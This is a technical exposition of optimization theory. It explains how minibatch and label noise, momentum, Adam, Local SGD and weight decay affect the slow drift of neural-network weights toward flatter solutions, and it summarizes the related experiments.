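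SGD normally gets close to an exact fit without landing on it, so some noise remains for a while. How far can that carry the weights? In the valley with loss ½κ(s)z², each step pushes s by ½ηκ′z² on average, and z² shrinks by a fraction of about 2ηκ per step. Adding up all the pushes, from an initial distance z₀, gives a total movement of about

κ′z₀²/(4κ)

The formula for the total distance the weights move along the floor contains neither the learning rate nor the number of steps. If z₀ = 0.1 and κ′ = κ, the weights move 0.0025, whether the run continues for another thousand steps or another billion. Most of this movement is the ordinary end of the descent, which would happen without any noise.

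The conclusion depends on the noise vanishing at the solution, and there are several ways in which it may not.

Minibatch noise acts like label noise when the training data contain contradictory labels. Suppose every input appears twice in the training set, once with the label y + δ and once with y − δ. The best any network can do is output y, leaving a loss of ½δ². A step that picks one example at random then has an error of +δ or −δ with equal probability, which is exactly label noise. Minibatch noise on such data causes a drift on the 1/η² timescale for as long as training continues. Language models are closer to this case than to exact regression, since many different words can follow the same text and the models' loss never reaches zero.

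Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is less clear-cut. *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues, 2023) cites a lemma of Wojtowytsch for the claim that cross-entropy noise has the same key properties as squared-loss noise. But cross-entropy approaches zero without reaching it, so the noise never quite stops, though it fades quickly. For an example the network already classifies confidently, the loss and the gradient's size are both about 1 − p, where p is the probability assigned to the right class. The noise variance is then proportional to the square of the loss, whereas with the squared loss it is proportional to the loss itself.

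When a linear classifier is trained on separable data, its loss falls roughly as 1/(ηk) after k steps. The random kicks from minibatch noise therefore shrink as 1/k, and the sum of their squares is finite, so the random part of the movement is bounded, as in exact regression. The weights keep growing, but the ordinary gradient drives this growth. When the labels are ambiguous, the loss levels off above zero and the minibatch noise persists, as with contradictory regression data.

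### Large learning rates keep the noise alive

The third way is to train with a learning rate so large that the loss stops falling. Andriushchenko and colleagues start from the fact that SGD with one example per step is exactly equivalent to full-batch gradient descent with a particular label noise, whose variance is proportional to the current training loss. If the loss stays roughly constant, SGD therefore behaves much like gradient descent with constant label noise. They conjecture that this holds over the whole trajectory and support the conjecture with experiments.

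The identity also gives a rough estimate of the drift's speed. In the drift formulas, a loss held at L acts approximately like an error of size δ on one example per step, with δ² = 2L, so the time constant 2/(η²δ²) of the earlier two-weight example becomes 1/(η²L). At η = 0.01, this is 100,000 steps when L = 0.1 and ten million when L = 0.001. A schedule that lowers the loss by cutting the learning rate therefore slows the drift both by shrinking η² and by reducing the noise.

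How large must the learning rate be? For regression data that the network can fit exactly, a short calculation gives a threshold. Take batches of one example, and suppose that |∇f|² is the same for all examples, in which case it equals the trace T of the Hessian. Close to the manifold, one step changes the squared distance from it by

−2ηL(2 − ηT)

on average. If T is below 2/η, the distance shrinks, the loss goes to zero and the noise dies with it. If T is above 2/η, the distance grows, and so does the noise. In a valley with varying curvature, the larger displacement pushes the weights towards flatter stretches until T falls below the threshold. At η = 0.01 the threshold is a trace of 200. Minibatch noise can therefore move the weights out of sharp regions, but it stops working once the solution is flat enough for the learning rate. Label noise has no such stopping point. Averaging over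 B examples can raise the threshold by a factor of up to B, which makes large batches even less effective.

Andriushchenko and colleagues study a model with one weight θ, which predicts xθ² for an input x. They prove that if all inputs lie between a and b, and the learning rate lies between 1/a² and 1.25/b², the loss stays within a band above zero indefinitely, and the weight eventually jumps from one side of the valley to the other at every step. This narrow range of learning rates exists only if b is less than about 1.12 times a, and all of it lies above the usual stability limit.

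Their experiments show the effect in less artificial settings. In a regression problem with 80 examples and 200 input variables, of which only 20 mattered, they kept the learning rate large for 10%, 30% or 50% of the run before cutting it. During this phase the training loss stayed at about 0.03 and seemed to have converged, but the solution became sparser. Longer phases led to lower final test loss. They also repeated Blanc and colleagues' 12-point curve-fitting task without the label noise. Cutting the learning rate after 50% of the run gave a much simpler curve than cutting it after 2%.

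A 100-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-100 in a basic setting had a test error of about 35% with large learning rates and 60% with small ones. In a late layer, a typical image activated 10–20% of the distinct features with large learning rates, compared with 50–60% with small ones. Andriushchenko and colleagues leave open whether the sparser features cause the lower test error. In the regression problem, full-batch gradient descent, which has no minibatch noise, did not find the sparsest solution even with large steps.

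This movement happens while the loss is well above its minimum, before the run reaches the minimizer manifold, so it is not strictly drift along that manifold. Theorems about what happens after arrival do not cover it, but in a run with a high initial learning rate it may account for much of the effect of noise on the final solution.

Noise also affects sharpness in this early phase. Full-batch training drives the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian up to about 2/η, but with minibatches it levels off lower. In *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026) derive the size of this gap from the balance of two forces. Descending the loss raises the largest eigenvalue at a rate α. Oscillation along the steepest direction, with mean square X, lowers it at a rate ½βX, where β measures how strongly the eigenvalue changes across weight space. This second force also turns shaking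 across a valley into movement along it. The two forces balance when X = 2α/β.

Noise adds η²σᵤ² to X at each step, where σᵤ² is the variance of the gradient noise along the steepest direction. For X to stay constant, the oscillation must shrink by the same amount each step, and it can only shrink if the eigenvalue is below 2/η. The resulting gap is

ΔS = ηβσᵤ²/(4α)

Because σᵤ² should be inversely proportional to the batch size, so should the gap.

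Liao and colleagues tested this on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at η = 0.01, where 2/η is 200. For a small fully connected network, the largest eigenvalue settled at 207.8 with full-batch descent, 207.4 with batches of 1,000 and 190.8 with batches of 50. The gap was bigger for a convolutional network, where the eigenvalue was about 131 at batch size 50 and 202 with full-batch descent. On a log-log plot of gap against batch size for the first network, the fitted slope was −1.27, while the formula predicts −1. The noise variance fell with a slope of −1.21 instead of −1, so most of the discrepancy comes from how the noise scales with batch size, not from the balance argument. The size of the gap that the formula predicts is harder to check because it is sensitive to how α is measured.

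These results show that ordinary minibatch noise visibly affects sharpness within a normal run, even without label noise or an exact fit, and that this effect almost disappears at large batch sizes. They do not give a drift time, and they concern the largest eigenvalue rather than the trace, at an equilibrium that the weights reach while the loss is still falling.

### Strong noise shortens the drift

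The label-noise drift time 2/(η²δ²) equals (2/η) × 1/(ηδ²), where 2/η is the timescale of the approach and 1/(ηδ²) is how many times slower the drift is. If the noise is strong enough that ηδ² is about 1, the drift takes on the order of 1/η steps, about as long as the approach.

HaoChen and colleagues proved a result in this regime. Their model predicts a weighted sum of d inputs, where each coefficient is the square of a trainable weight. Only r of the true coefficients are nonzero, and the number of examples is on the order of r², far fewer than d. All weights start at a value τ, which may be large. SGD with label noise of size δ then runs in three phases (leaving out constants and logarithmic factors):

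1. a few steps at learning rate 1/δ;
2. a main phase of 1/η steps at η = 1/δ²;
3. a final phase of 1/η steps at η = ε²/δ², which brings the remaining error in every weight below ε.

This recovers the true coefficients from any such starting point with probability at least 0.9. In the main phase ηδ² is about 1, so 1/η steps are enough. HaoChen and colleagues stress that their analysis requires this ratio of noise to gradient to be sufficiently large.

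A drift time of 1/η can still be long in practice. The theorem requires δ to be at least about τ²d². With 100 inputs and τ = 1, δ is about 10,000, the learning rate in the main phase is about 10⁻⁸, and the phase lasts about 100 million steps. The theorem removes the separation between the approach and the drift, but with label errors thousands of times larger than the labels and a correspondingly tiny learning rate.

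In the two-weight network with label 0, strong label noise of size δ = 10 would cut the time constant to 200 steps at an ordinary learning rate of η = 0.01. But the typical distance from the valley floor, √(ηδ²/2), would then be about 0.7, which is comparable to the starting value u = 1. The weights would be too far from the floor for their motion to be described as a slow drift along it. To end up near an exact fit, the run would have to lower its learning rate again, as in the third phase of the theorem.

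The shape of the noise matters as well as its strength. When HaoChen and colleagues added label noise to the large-batch training of an image classifier on CIFAR-100, accuracy improved by about 15%, matching that of small batches. Gaussian noise of equal strength in all directions improved it by only about 2%, even with its variance tuned. In their regression model, this Gaussian noise made the weights diverge. It doesn't fade as the weights shrink, so it doesn't push them toward small values, and they keep wandering over an unbounded set of solutions.

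### Directions in which the noise vanishes

Label noise and minibatch noise both act through ∇f, the sensitivity of the output to the weights, so neither can move the weights where ∇f is zero on every training example. The forum post *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* explores the consequences in losses with one or two weights. For models that are polynomial in the weights and linear in the data, with random errors in the training labels, it shows that the covariance of the gradient noise near a critical point is proportional to the Hessian. The noise therefore vanishes in directions where the loss has no curvature, which the post calls degenerate.

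In the first two-dimensional example, the loss is zero along a line and curves upwards on either side of it. The mechanism described in the previous section makes the runs zigzag along the line towards its flattest point, the origin.

In another example, the valley has no curvature across it either, because its walls rise more slowly than a parabola. The runs approached the line along the valley floor and stopped at a constant distance from the flattest point, although no barrier blocked the way.

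An output such as f = sz², with label 0, shows why. The valley floor is z = 0, and the output's derivative across the valley, with respect to z, is 2sz, so a label error ξ moves z by an amount proportional to z, which is zero on the floor. With ordinary curvature, as in f = sz, the derivative is s and label errors keep moving z. Label noise therefore does not fully solve the problem of fading minibatch noise, because it also needs some curvature across the valley.

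The post's evidence comes only from toy models, and complete sticking is probably rare in a large network that fits its data. As described earlier, Cooper showed that a typical solution has as many curved directions as there are training examples, so label noise can perturb the weights in many directions. Individual parts of a network can still get stuck. A ReLU unit that outputs zero on every training example contributes nothing to ∇f, so label and minibatch noise can't change its incoming weights unless changes in earlier layers reactivate it.

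## Momentum, Adam and averaging across workers

The drift times so far apply to plain SGD, where each gradient moves the weights only once and training is a single stream of steps. Most real runs use momentum or Adam, and large runs spread the work over many processors. Momentum speeds up the drift by raising the effective learning rate. Adam makes the drift's speed largely independent of the noise level and changes its direction. Local SGD, in which processors train separately for a while and then average their weights, can multiply the drift's speed by up to the number of processors.

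### Momentum and the effective learning rate

With momentum, the optimizer keeps a fading sum m of past gradients and moves the weights along it:

m ← βm + gradient

θ ← θ − ηm

The momentum coefficient β lies between 0 and 1 and is often 0.9. Each gradient moves the weights by η times itself on the first step, βη times itself on the second, β²η times itself on the third, and so on. These multipliers add up to η/(1−β), the effective learning rate, which is ten times η when β = 0.9.

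Cowsik, Can and Glorioso (2022), in *Flatter, Faster*, worked out what this does to the drift. They consider noise of strength ε in the gradient, which for label noise corresponds to the label error δ. Their estimate has three steps, leaving out constants that depend on the network:

1. Across the valley, the weights reach a steady spread after about 1/(1−β) steps. The variance of that spread is ε²η/(1−β), so it grows with the effective learning rate.
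2. As with plain SGD, the spread creates an average slope along the floor, proportional to the variance. Momentum sums this slope over about 1/(1−β) steps, so m along the floor averages ε²η/(1−β)².
3. Each step moves the weights by η times m, which is ε²η²/(1−β)².

The drift time is therefore

(1−β)²/(ε²η²)

At β = 0, the drift time scales as 1/η². Raising β to 0.9 at the same η makes the drift a hundred times faster.

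This can't go on forever, because the push along the floor depends on a spread that takes about 1/(1−β) steps to build up. Raising β shortens the drift but lengthens the settling, and the slower of the two determines how long the whole process takes. The best β makes them equal, which happens when (1−β)³ is proportional to ε²η². With the noise level fixed, that means

1 − β = Cη^(2/3)

for some constant C. At this setting, the drift takes on the order of η^(−2/3) steps instead of η^(−2).

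The two-weight network with label 0 illustrates the trade-off. The table uses η = 0.01, a label error of δ = 0.1 and a starting value of u = 1.

| β | Effective learning rate | Steps to settle across the valley | Time constant of the drift, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 100 | 2,000,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 20 | 20,000 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.999 | 10 | 2,000 | 2 by the formula |

The formula fails in the last row. The spread takes about 2,000 steps to build up, so the drift can't finish in two steps. The whole process is about ten times slower than at β = 0.99. Even at the optimum the estimate is rough, because the formula assumes the settling is much faster than the drift.

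Cowsik and colleagues simulated a larger version of this network, with many hidden units and five random training examples whose labels were all zero. They varied η from 0.001 to 0.1, set 1−β = Cη^γ for a range of exponents γ, and measured how long the weights took to approach the flattest point. As predicted, the time scaled as η^(−2(1−γ)) for γ below 2/3 and as η^(−γ) above it, and γ = 2/3 was fastest. The fitted C was about 0.2, compared with a theoretical value of 0.17. Networks with tanh and ReLU units had the same best exponent and a similar constant.

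### The test on an image classifier

The more demanding test used ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10. Cowsik and colleagues first trained the network by full-batch gradient descent, without label noise, until it classified every training image correctly, which put it on the valley floor. From there they ran SGD with label noise for a fixed number of epochs (passes through the training data), repeating the run for many values of β and η. Runs with more noise end farther up the valley walls, which would distort the comparison, so they moved the weights back down to the floor before measuring test accuracy.

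The β that gave the best test accuracy at each learning rate η was fitted by 1−β = 0.11 η^0.660, with an exponent very close to the predicted 2/3. At η = 1 the fit gives β = 0.89, close to the usual 0.9. It would give about 0.976 at η = 0.1 and about 0.995 at η = 0.01, so if the fit holds at those rates, using β = 0.9 there makes the drift much slower than it could be.

This is good evidence for the exponent, because it's hard to see why an unrelated effect would produce 2/3. But the experiment measured test accuracy, not movement along the floor. Connecting the two requires assuming that runs that drift farther reach flatter solutions and that flatter solutions generalize better, and the evidence on flatness and generalization is mixed, as the first section described. The experiment also doesn't measure the drift time. It shows which β makes the best use of a fixed budget when training starts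 on the floor, but not whether the drift finished within that budget.

The constant C doesn't transfer easily either. In the two-layer linear network, it is the cube root of ε²μ/(Pn), where μ measures the size of the inputs, P is the number of training examples and n is the number of hidden units. C is therefore smaller for larger networks and datasets, and the best β is closer to 1. The formula assumes full-batch training, in which label errors on different examples partly cancel.

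### Whether momentum itself speeds anything up

Wang, Malladi and colleagues (2023) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *The Marginal Value of Momentum for Small Learning Rate SGD*. They prove that SGD with momentum and plain SGD follow the same slow dynamics along the minimizer manifold over about 1/η² steps, so momentum doesn't change the direction or speed of the drift. Damian and colleagues had already proved that the bias toward flat solutions remains when momentum is added.

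The two results agree once the comparison is made at the same effective learning rate. Writing h for η/(1−β), the drift time of Cowsik and colleagues is

(1−β)²/(ε²η²) = 1/(ε²h²)

which is the plain SGD formula at learning rate h. Cowsik and colleagues keep η fixed and raise β, so h rises and the drift speeds up. Wang and colleagues keep h fixed, so nothing changes. In the table above, plain SGD at η = 0.1 has the same drift time of 20,000 steps as β = 0.9 with η = 0.01.

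Momentum averages over many gradients, but it barely reduces how far noise moves the weights over a long run. Wang and colleagues explain why with a simple example in which every gradient is a constant plus independent Gaussian noise. At β = 0.9, momentum cuts the variance of each step by a factor of 19, so the path looks much smoother. But successive steps are correlated, because the same gradient noise contributes to many of them. After k steps, the variance of the weights' position is lower than that of plain SGD by at most about nine and a half steps' worth of noise, which is negligible over a run of thousands of steps. A smooth training curve therefore doesn't mean that the weights are wandering less.

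Momentum does help when the steepest direction limits the learning rate. In a direction of curvature κ, momentum raises the limit on η from 2/κ to 2(1+β)/κ, so the effective learning rate can reach 2(1+β)/((1−β)κ). At β = 0.9 that is 38/κ, or 19 times the limit for plain SGD. If the sharpest curvature is 100, plain SGD is unstable at a learning rate of 1, but momentum with η = 0.01 and β = 0.99 has an effective rate of 1 and stays stable. The gain that Cowsik and colleagues found is real in this regime, because plain SGD couldn't match it by raising its learning rate.

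The experiments of Wang and colleagues agree with this. Momentum helped little when they trained on ImageNet with small to medium batches or fine-tuned a language model, RoBERTa-large, where the best learning rate is not very large. With large batches, momentum was stable at learning rates where plain SGD was not, and it performed better. That advantage shrank or disappeared when they ran both methods with the algorithm of Li, Malladi and Arora described earlier, which brings training closer to its continuous-time limit.

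The equivalence has also been shown to hold only within a limited range. For the shorter horizon of about 1/η steps, Wang and colleagues bound the difference between the two methods by a multiple of √η/(1−β), where η is the learning rate before the momentum factor is applied. This bound is small only if 1−β is much larger than √η. The optimum of Cowsik and colleagues, with 1−β proportional to η^(2/3), falls outside that range when η is small. Once 1−β drops below roughly √η, the weights also swing back and forth across the valley floor as they settle. This swinging doesn't change the drift formula for label noise, but it can change the direction of the drift for noise of a different shape.

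Estimates of drift time should use the effective learning rate, η/(1−β). An image classifier trained with η = 0.1 and β = 0.9 has an effective learning rate of 1, so each step contributes a hundred times as much to the drift as an estimate using 0.1² would give. Some versions of momentum multiply each new gradient by 1−β before adding it to the sum. In that case η is already the effective learning rate, and dividing it by 1−β would make the estimated drift time a hundred times too short at β = 0.9.

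### Adam

Adam uses that second convention, and it also gives every weight its own step size. It keeps two running averages for each weight: m, the average of recent gradients, and q, the average of recent squared gradients. Each step moves the weight by

−η m/(√q + ϵ)

where ϵ is a tiny constant, typically 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. Two numbers, β₁ and β₂, set how long the averages last. A weight with large gradients therefore gets a small multiplier, and one with small gradients gets a large one.

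In the paper with the elliptical valley described earlier, Li and colleagues prove that the timescale of the drift stays at about 1/η² steps. Adam first reaches the neighbourhood of the manifold in about (1/η) log(1/η) steps. A slow SDE then approximates the weights for T/η² steps, with an error of order η^0.25 up to logarithmic factors. The SDE has an extra equation for q, because the multipliers change as the weights drift. β₁ has no effect on where the drift leads.

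Adam's drift leads to different solutions from SGD's, though. Under label noise, SGD lowers tr(H), the sum of the diagonal entries of the Hessian, while Adam lowers tr(Diag(H)^(1/2)), the sum of their square roots. The square roots appear because Adam divides by √q. At a solution, the gradient is pure label noise, so q for weight j is proportional to Hⱼⱼ, the curvature in that weight's own direction. Adam therefore weights the slope of each Hⱼⱼ by 1/√Hⱼⱼ, which gives the slope of √Hⱼⱼ up to a factor of two. In the elliptical valley, Adam also moved toward flatter solutions, but it reached a point closer to a coordinate axis instead of reaching a tip.

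### Whether the noise level cancels

The drift time of plain SGD is proportional to 1/δ². Adam divides by √q, which is proportional to δ. Does Adam's drift time still depend on the noise level?

It does in the two-weight network whose solutions satisfy uv = 1. Near the balanced point u = v = 1, both weights have gradients of size about δ, so Adam behaves like SGD with a learning rate of about η/δ:

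- Each label error moves the weights by about η, whatever its size.
- The pull back to the floor has strength 2η/δ, so more noise means a weaker pull. The variance across the valley settles at ηδ/4.
- The resulting push changes the difference u − v by a fraction η²/2 at each step. One factor of δ from the variance cancels the 1/δ in the learning rate.

The time constant is therefore 2/η² steps, regardless of δ. At η = 0.001 that is two million steps. Plain SGD at the same learning rate would need 100 million steps for δ = 0.1 and one million for δ = 1.

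The same cancellation holds for larger networks. If the multipliers stay roughly constant over the time it takes to settle, Adam is equivalent to SGD on rescaled weights. The drift is then proportional to δ² from the label noise, times two factors of 1/√q, one from the sharpness measure and one from the movement itself. Each factor contributes 1/δ, so together they cancel the δ². The drift term in the proof by Li and colleagues has this form. Their simplified equation for label noise, as printed, has an extra factor of 1/√q, which would make the drift slower as the noise grows, but the two-weight network calculation supports the version without it.

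The cancellation fails if δ is not much larger than η, because the pull in the second step becomes so strong that the weights overshoot the floor. It also fails if √q falls to the level of ϵ, because the division then stops adjusting to the noise and Adam behaves like SGD with a learning rate of η/ϵ. Minibatch noise shrinks as the fit becomes exact, but q shrinks too, so Adam partly restores the step size. This may let some drift continue where plain SGD would stop, though the theorem does not prove it.

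Ordinary training also breaks some of the theorem's assumptions. The theorem requires 1−β₂ to shrink in proportion to η², so that q changes about as slowly as the weights drift. With the common settings η = 0.001 and β₂ = 0.999, q averages over about 1,000 steps and the drift takes on the order of a million, so q should adjust much faster than the weights drift. The calculation above covers this case, but Li and colleagues analyze a different limit and note that a fast-changing q makes the drift harder to characterize. They also leave out weight decay, which practitioners routinely use with Adam.

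### What Adam's different destination changes

The effect of the square root is clear in a regression model where each coefficient is u² − v². At the flattest solutions, at least one of u and v is zero for each coefficient, and the diagonal Hessian entry for the other is four times the coefficient's absolute value. SGD therefore lowers the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, while Adam lowers the sum of the square roots of those absolute values.

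Suppose two solutions fit the data equally well, one with coefficients 1 and 0 and the other with ½ and ½. The absolute values sum to 1 in both cases, so SGD favors neither. The square roots sum to 1 for the first and about 1.41 for the second, so Adam favors the first, which is sparse.

Li and colleagues tested this with 10,000 coefficients, only 50 of them nonzero. Adam's test loss dropped sharply toward zero at around 420 training examples, while SGD's fell more gradually as they added data. They also built a family of optimizers that divide by q raised to a power λ, where λ = 0 gives SGD with momentum and λ = ½ gives Adam. Even a small positive λ gave the same sudden recovery as Adam, which suggests that dividing by a power of q causes it.

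In matrix factorization, Adam ended with a higher test error than SGD at a similar training error. The task was to recover a low-rank matrix from a limited number of measurements, using a linear network with two or five layers and label noise. Earlier work by Gatmiry and others had shown that a small Hessian trace roughly corresponds to a small nuclear norm, which favours low-rank matrices. As expected, Adam sharply reduced the sum of square roots, while the trace stayed high and sometimes rose.

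The difference arises because Adam rescales individual weights, which makes its measure of sharpness depend on which directions the weights represent. In the regression model, each coefficient has its own pair of weights, so those directions match the structure of the problem. They don't match it in matrix factorization, because low rank is a property of the whole matrix rather than of individual entries.

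These experiments examine where the drift leads. In the regression experiment, the runs continued until the training and test losses had converged, so they don't show how much of the drift would happen within a fixed training budget. They do show that two runs on the same data, one with SGD and one with Adam, can complete their drift and end at different solutions.

### Why averaging across workers strengthens the drift

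Large training runs usually divide each batch among several processors, or workers. In the standard method, parallel SGD, the workers average their gradients at every step, which gives the same result as SGD on one machine with the full batch. In Local SGD, each worker instead takes H steps on its own share of the data, and then the workers average their weights and start the next round from the average. Engineers introduced Local SGD to reduce communication, but it sometimes also improves test accuracy.

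Gu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Why (and When) Does Local SGD Generalize Better Than SGD?*, attribute Local SGD's better generalization to noise-driven drift. If K workers split a batch of B examples, each uses only B/K examples, so its gradients are noisier. A worker training alone would eventually spread across the valley with K times the variance of parallel SGD, and this larger spread would push it along the valley floor K times as hard.

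Averaging the workers' weights cancels most of their displacement across the valley, because the noise pushes them randomly to either side. This brings the variance in that direction back down to the level of parallel SGD. Averaging keeps the movement along the valley floor, where the noise has pushed all the workers the same way, toward flatter stretches.

The size of the gain depends on how long the workers train apart. After each averaging, their spread starts from the parallel SGD level and climbs toward K times that level. In a valley with curvature κ, averaging the spread over a round of H steps gives a push that is stronger than that of parallel SGD by a factor of

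1 + (K−1) ψ(2ηκH), with ψ(x) = 1 − (1 − e^(−x))/x

The function ψ(x) rises from 0 to 1 as x grows. With 16 workers, the push is about 6.5 times as strong as in parallel SGD when 2ηκH = 1, and 14.5 times when it is 10. If H is 1, or too small for the spread to grow, Local SGD drifts no faster than parallel SGD.

Noise other than label noise can also make the weights diffuse along the floor. Each worker's smaller batch multiplies the variance of this diffusion by K, but the workers' random movements are independent, so averaging them divides the variance by K. The diffusion is therefore the same as in parallel SGD, while the directed drift is up to K times stronger.

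Raising the learning rate of parallel SGD would not have the same effect, because it strengthens both the drift and the diffusion. With label noise there is only drift, so Local SGD with K workers and long rounds should behave like parallel SGD with a learning rate √K times as large, provided that rate is small enough for the theory to apply.

Gu and colleagues proved this for runs of about 1/η² steps. They also proved that Local SGD and parallel SGD stay close for about 1/η steps, so a difference can only emerge later. Their error bound of order η^0.25, up to logarithmic factors, also covers plain SGD, which is the single-worker case. It was the first bound on how fast the slow SDE for SGD becomes accurate as η shrinks, a question the theorem of Li, Wang and Arora had left open. Its constants are still unknown, so it doesn't give a drift time for a particular network.

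### What the Local SGD experiments found

Before Gu and colleagues' work, it was unclear when Local SGD helps. One group found that switching from parallel to Local SGD at the first learning-rate cut improved accuracy, especially on CIFAR-10. A later study on ImageNet found that switching so early could hurt, and suggested that the benefit was only temporary. Gu and colleagues varied the learning rate, the length of training and H separately, keeping the learning rate constant within each run. They found that Local SGD did better than parallel SGD if the learning rate was small, training was long enough and H suited the learning rate.

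Local SGD needed both a small learning rate and long enough training to improve on parallel SGD. On CIFAR-10, it helped a run from random initial weights at η = 0.32, but at η = 3.2 it had trouble reducing the loss and ended with lower test accuracy. When training started from an already trained network, the benefit disappeared at η = 1.6. In some runs, Local SGD was worse than parallel SGD for the first few epochs and overtook it later. Training beyond the original budget increased its advantage.

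To check whether the gain remained in a fair comparison, they also tuned the learning rate for parallel SGD and ran Local SGD at the same rate. Both runs started from a parallel SGD checkpoint.

| | CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Total batch size | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Learning rate η | 0.5 | 0.064 |
| Local steps per round, H | 750 | 26 |
| Training after the checkpoint | 250 epochs, about 3,000 steps | 50 epochs, about 7,800 steps |
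| Number of averaging rounds | about 4 | about 300 |
| Gain in test accuracy over parallel SGD | 1.1% | 0.3% |

The step counts follow from the sizes of the two datasets. On CIFAR-10, averaging the workers' weights about four times in the whole run gave a better result than averaging their gradients 3,000 times.

The effect of H also followed the theory. In the formula above, the strength of the drift depends on the product ηH, so cutting the learning rate weakens the benefit unless H rises. The earlier ImageNet study kept H constant and saw the improvement disappear after the next learning rate cut. Gu and colleagues reproduced this and showed that increasing H after the cut preserves the improvement. Too large an H lowers accuracy, because the workers move too far from the floor for their average to stay near it. On ImageNet, accuracy rose and then fell as H increased, at every learning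 rate they tried.

A separate experiment tested the role of diffusion by adding workers while keeping η, H and each worker's batch size fixed. According to the theory, this reduces the diffusion and leaves the drift unchanged. Test accuracy rose. Parallel SGD with a higher learning rate, chosen to try to match Local SGD, still fell about 2% short, as one would expect if the extra diffusion hurts accuracy.

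### What the gains imply about drift time

These experiments are among the more direct evidence that slow drift matters in practical networks. The effect is absent or negative at first, grows with the length of training and depends on ηH in the predicted way, which is hard to explain by a general improvement in optimization. Its growth with longer training also suggests that the drift hadn't finished by the end of the original runs.

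A rough calculation supports the same conclusion. The sum of the squared learning rates is about 750 for the CIFAR-10 run and 32 for the ImageNet run. Parallel SGD averages the noise over the whole batch, so its drift is proportional to these sums divided by the batch size, or about 0.18 and 0.004. In the two-weight network with a label error of 1, one time constant of drift corresponds to a value of 2. Local SGD could raise the two values to at most about 2.9 and 1 with 16 workers on CIFAR-10 and 256 on ImageNet, the base settings in Gu and colleagues' batch-size experiments. The comparison is crude, because the noise and curvature of a real network may differ greatly from those of the toy model. But it makes it plausible that parallel SGD completes only a small part of the drift in such runs while Local SGD completes much more.

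By the same arithmetic, bigger batches don't increase the total drift of parallel SGD under the common rule of scaling the learning rate in proportion to the batch size and keeping the number of epochs fixed. Doubling the batch size and learning rate halves the number of steps, quadruples η² and halves the noise variance, so the total drift stays the same. Gu and colleagues prove this for their slow SDE, and in their experiments test accuracy changed only slightly under this rule.

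None of this measures the drift time. Gu and colleagues recorded test accuracy but not the weights or the sharpness, so one has to assume that the gain comes from flatter solutions. Unfinished drift is also only one possible explanation. Ordinary minibatch noise includes diffusion, and with a stronger drift against the same diffusion, Local SGD would settle closer to the flattest solutions even if parallel SGD had finished its own drift. In that case Local SGD would have changed where the run ends up, not just how soon it gets there. The gains are also small, 0.3% on ImageNet, so the drift that parallel SGD misses may not matter much for accuracy on ordinary test images. It could still affect which of several equally accurate solutions a run finds.

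The networks in these experiments don't fully satisfy the theory's assumptions either. ResNets contain normalization layers, and engineers usually train them with weight decay. Gu and colleagues note that this combination leaves the regularized loss without fixed points and makes the drift happen in fewer than 1/η² steps, so the time these runs needed may be a poor guide to how long the drift takes in networks without it.

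## Weight decay in normalized networks

In networks with both normalization layers and weight decay, the natural timescale of the drift is 1/(ηλ) steps instead of 1/η², where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay.

### Why only the direction of the weights matters

A normalization layer rescales the signals inside a network to a standard size. Batch normalization, which is common in image classifiers, subtracts each unit's average over the minibatch and divides by its standard deviation. If the weights feeding such a layer become ten times larger, so do the signals, and the division undoes the change. The output therefore depends on the direction of the weight vector but not on its length, a property called scale invariance.

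The two-weight loss x²/(x²+y²) is scale-invariant. It equals ½ at both (1, 1) and (10, 10), but its gradient is a tenth as large at the second point. For any scale-invariant loss, multiplying the weights w by c divides the gradient by c and the Hessian by c². The gradient is also perpendicular to w, because moving along w doesn't change the loss.

One training step turns the weight vector by an angle proportional to η/|w|², because a longer vector has a smaller gradient and a given displacement turns it by a smaller angle. This ratio is the effective learning rate for the direction, and doubling the length of the weights cuts it to a quarter.

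The output layer usually has no normalization after it, so it is not scale-invariant. Theoretical work often freezes it. In one experiment in *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026), weight decay shrank two scale-invariant layers much more than the output layer.

### How weight decay sets the step size

Weight decay shrinks the weights by a fraction ηλ at every step:

w ← (1 − ηλ) w − η × gradient

Shrinking a weight vector doesn't change its direction. *From Learning Rates to Rotational Schedules* (2026) shows that, for a given length, the shrink factor affects the direction only by changing the step size from η to η/(1−ηλ), a tiny difference. Weight decay therefore acts mainly by controlling the vector's length.

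The length settles where two effects balance. Write G for |w|² and σ² for the variance of the gradient noise when the weights have length 1. At length |w| the variance is σ²/G. The noise is perpendicular to w, so by Pythagoras each step adds η²σ²/G to G, while weight decay removes about 2ηλG. These are equal when

G = σ√(η/(2λ))

The effective learning rate η/G is then √(2ηλ)/σ, and each step turns the weights by an angle of about √(2ηλ). With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, this is 0.01 radians, or 0.6 degrees. The angle doesn't depend on the noise level, because stronger noise makes the weights longer, which weakens its effect on their direction. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025) derives an equivalent result for each normalized layer separately, so in the idealized model these layers all turn at the same rate.

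Li, Lyu and Arora (2020), in *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses*, give an exact argument for why the product matters. If one measures the weights in units of √η, writing w = √η w′, scale invariance turns the update into

w′ ← (1 − ηλ) w′ − gradient at w′

The learning rate now appears only in the product ηλ and in the initial length of w′. Li, Lyu and Arora call ηλ the intrinsic learning rate. They trained two copies of a 32-layer ResNet, starting with the same settings, and halved η in one and λ in the other at the same seven epochs. The two copies had almost the same effective learning rate and accuracy for most of the run.

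Roughly the same balance holds for AdamW, which is Adam with separate weight decay. Its step length barely depends on the size of the gradient, and the balance again gives a turn of about √(2ηλ) per step if successive updates are independent. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) includes the correlation between updates, which changes the constant. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) cautions that the simple formula for the weight vector's length is inaccurate in practice.

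This mechanism also keeps the weights moving when the noise fades. Minibatch noise vanishes as a network fits every example, and in ordinary regression the weights then stop. In a normalized network, weight decay keeps shrinking the weights while the gradients are small, which raises the effective learning rate. Li, Lyu and Arora saw an extreme case when they trained the ResNet on 1,000 images with full-batch gradient descent. It easily reached 100% training accuracy but could not stay there, because the weights shrank until the loss rose sharply again.

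### The Fast Equilibrium Conjecture

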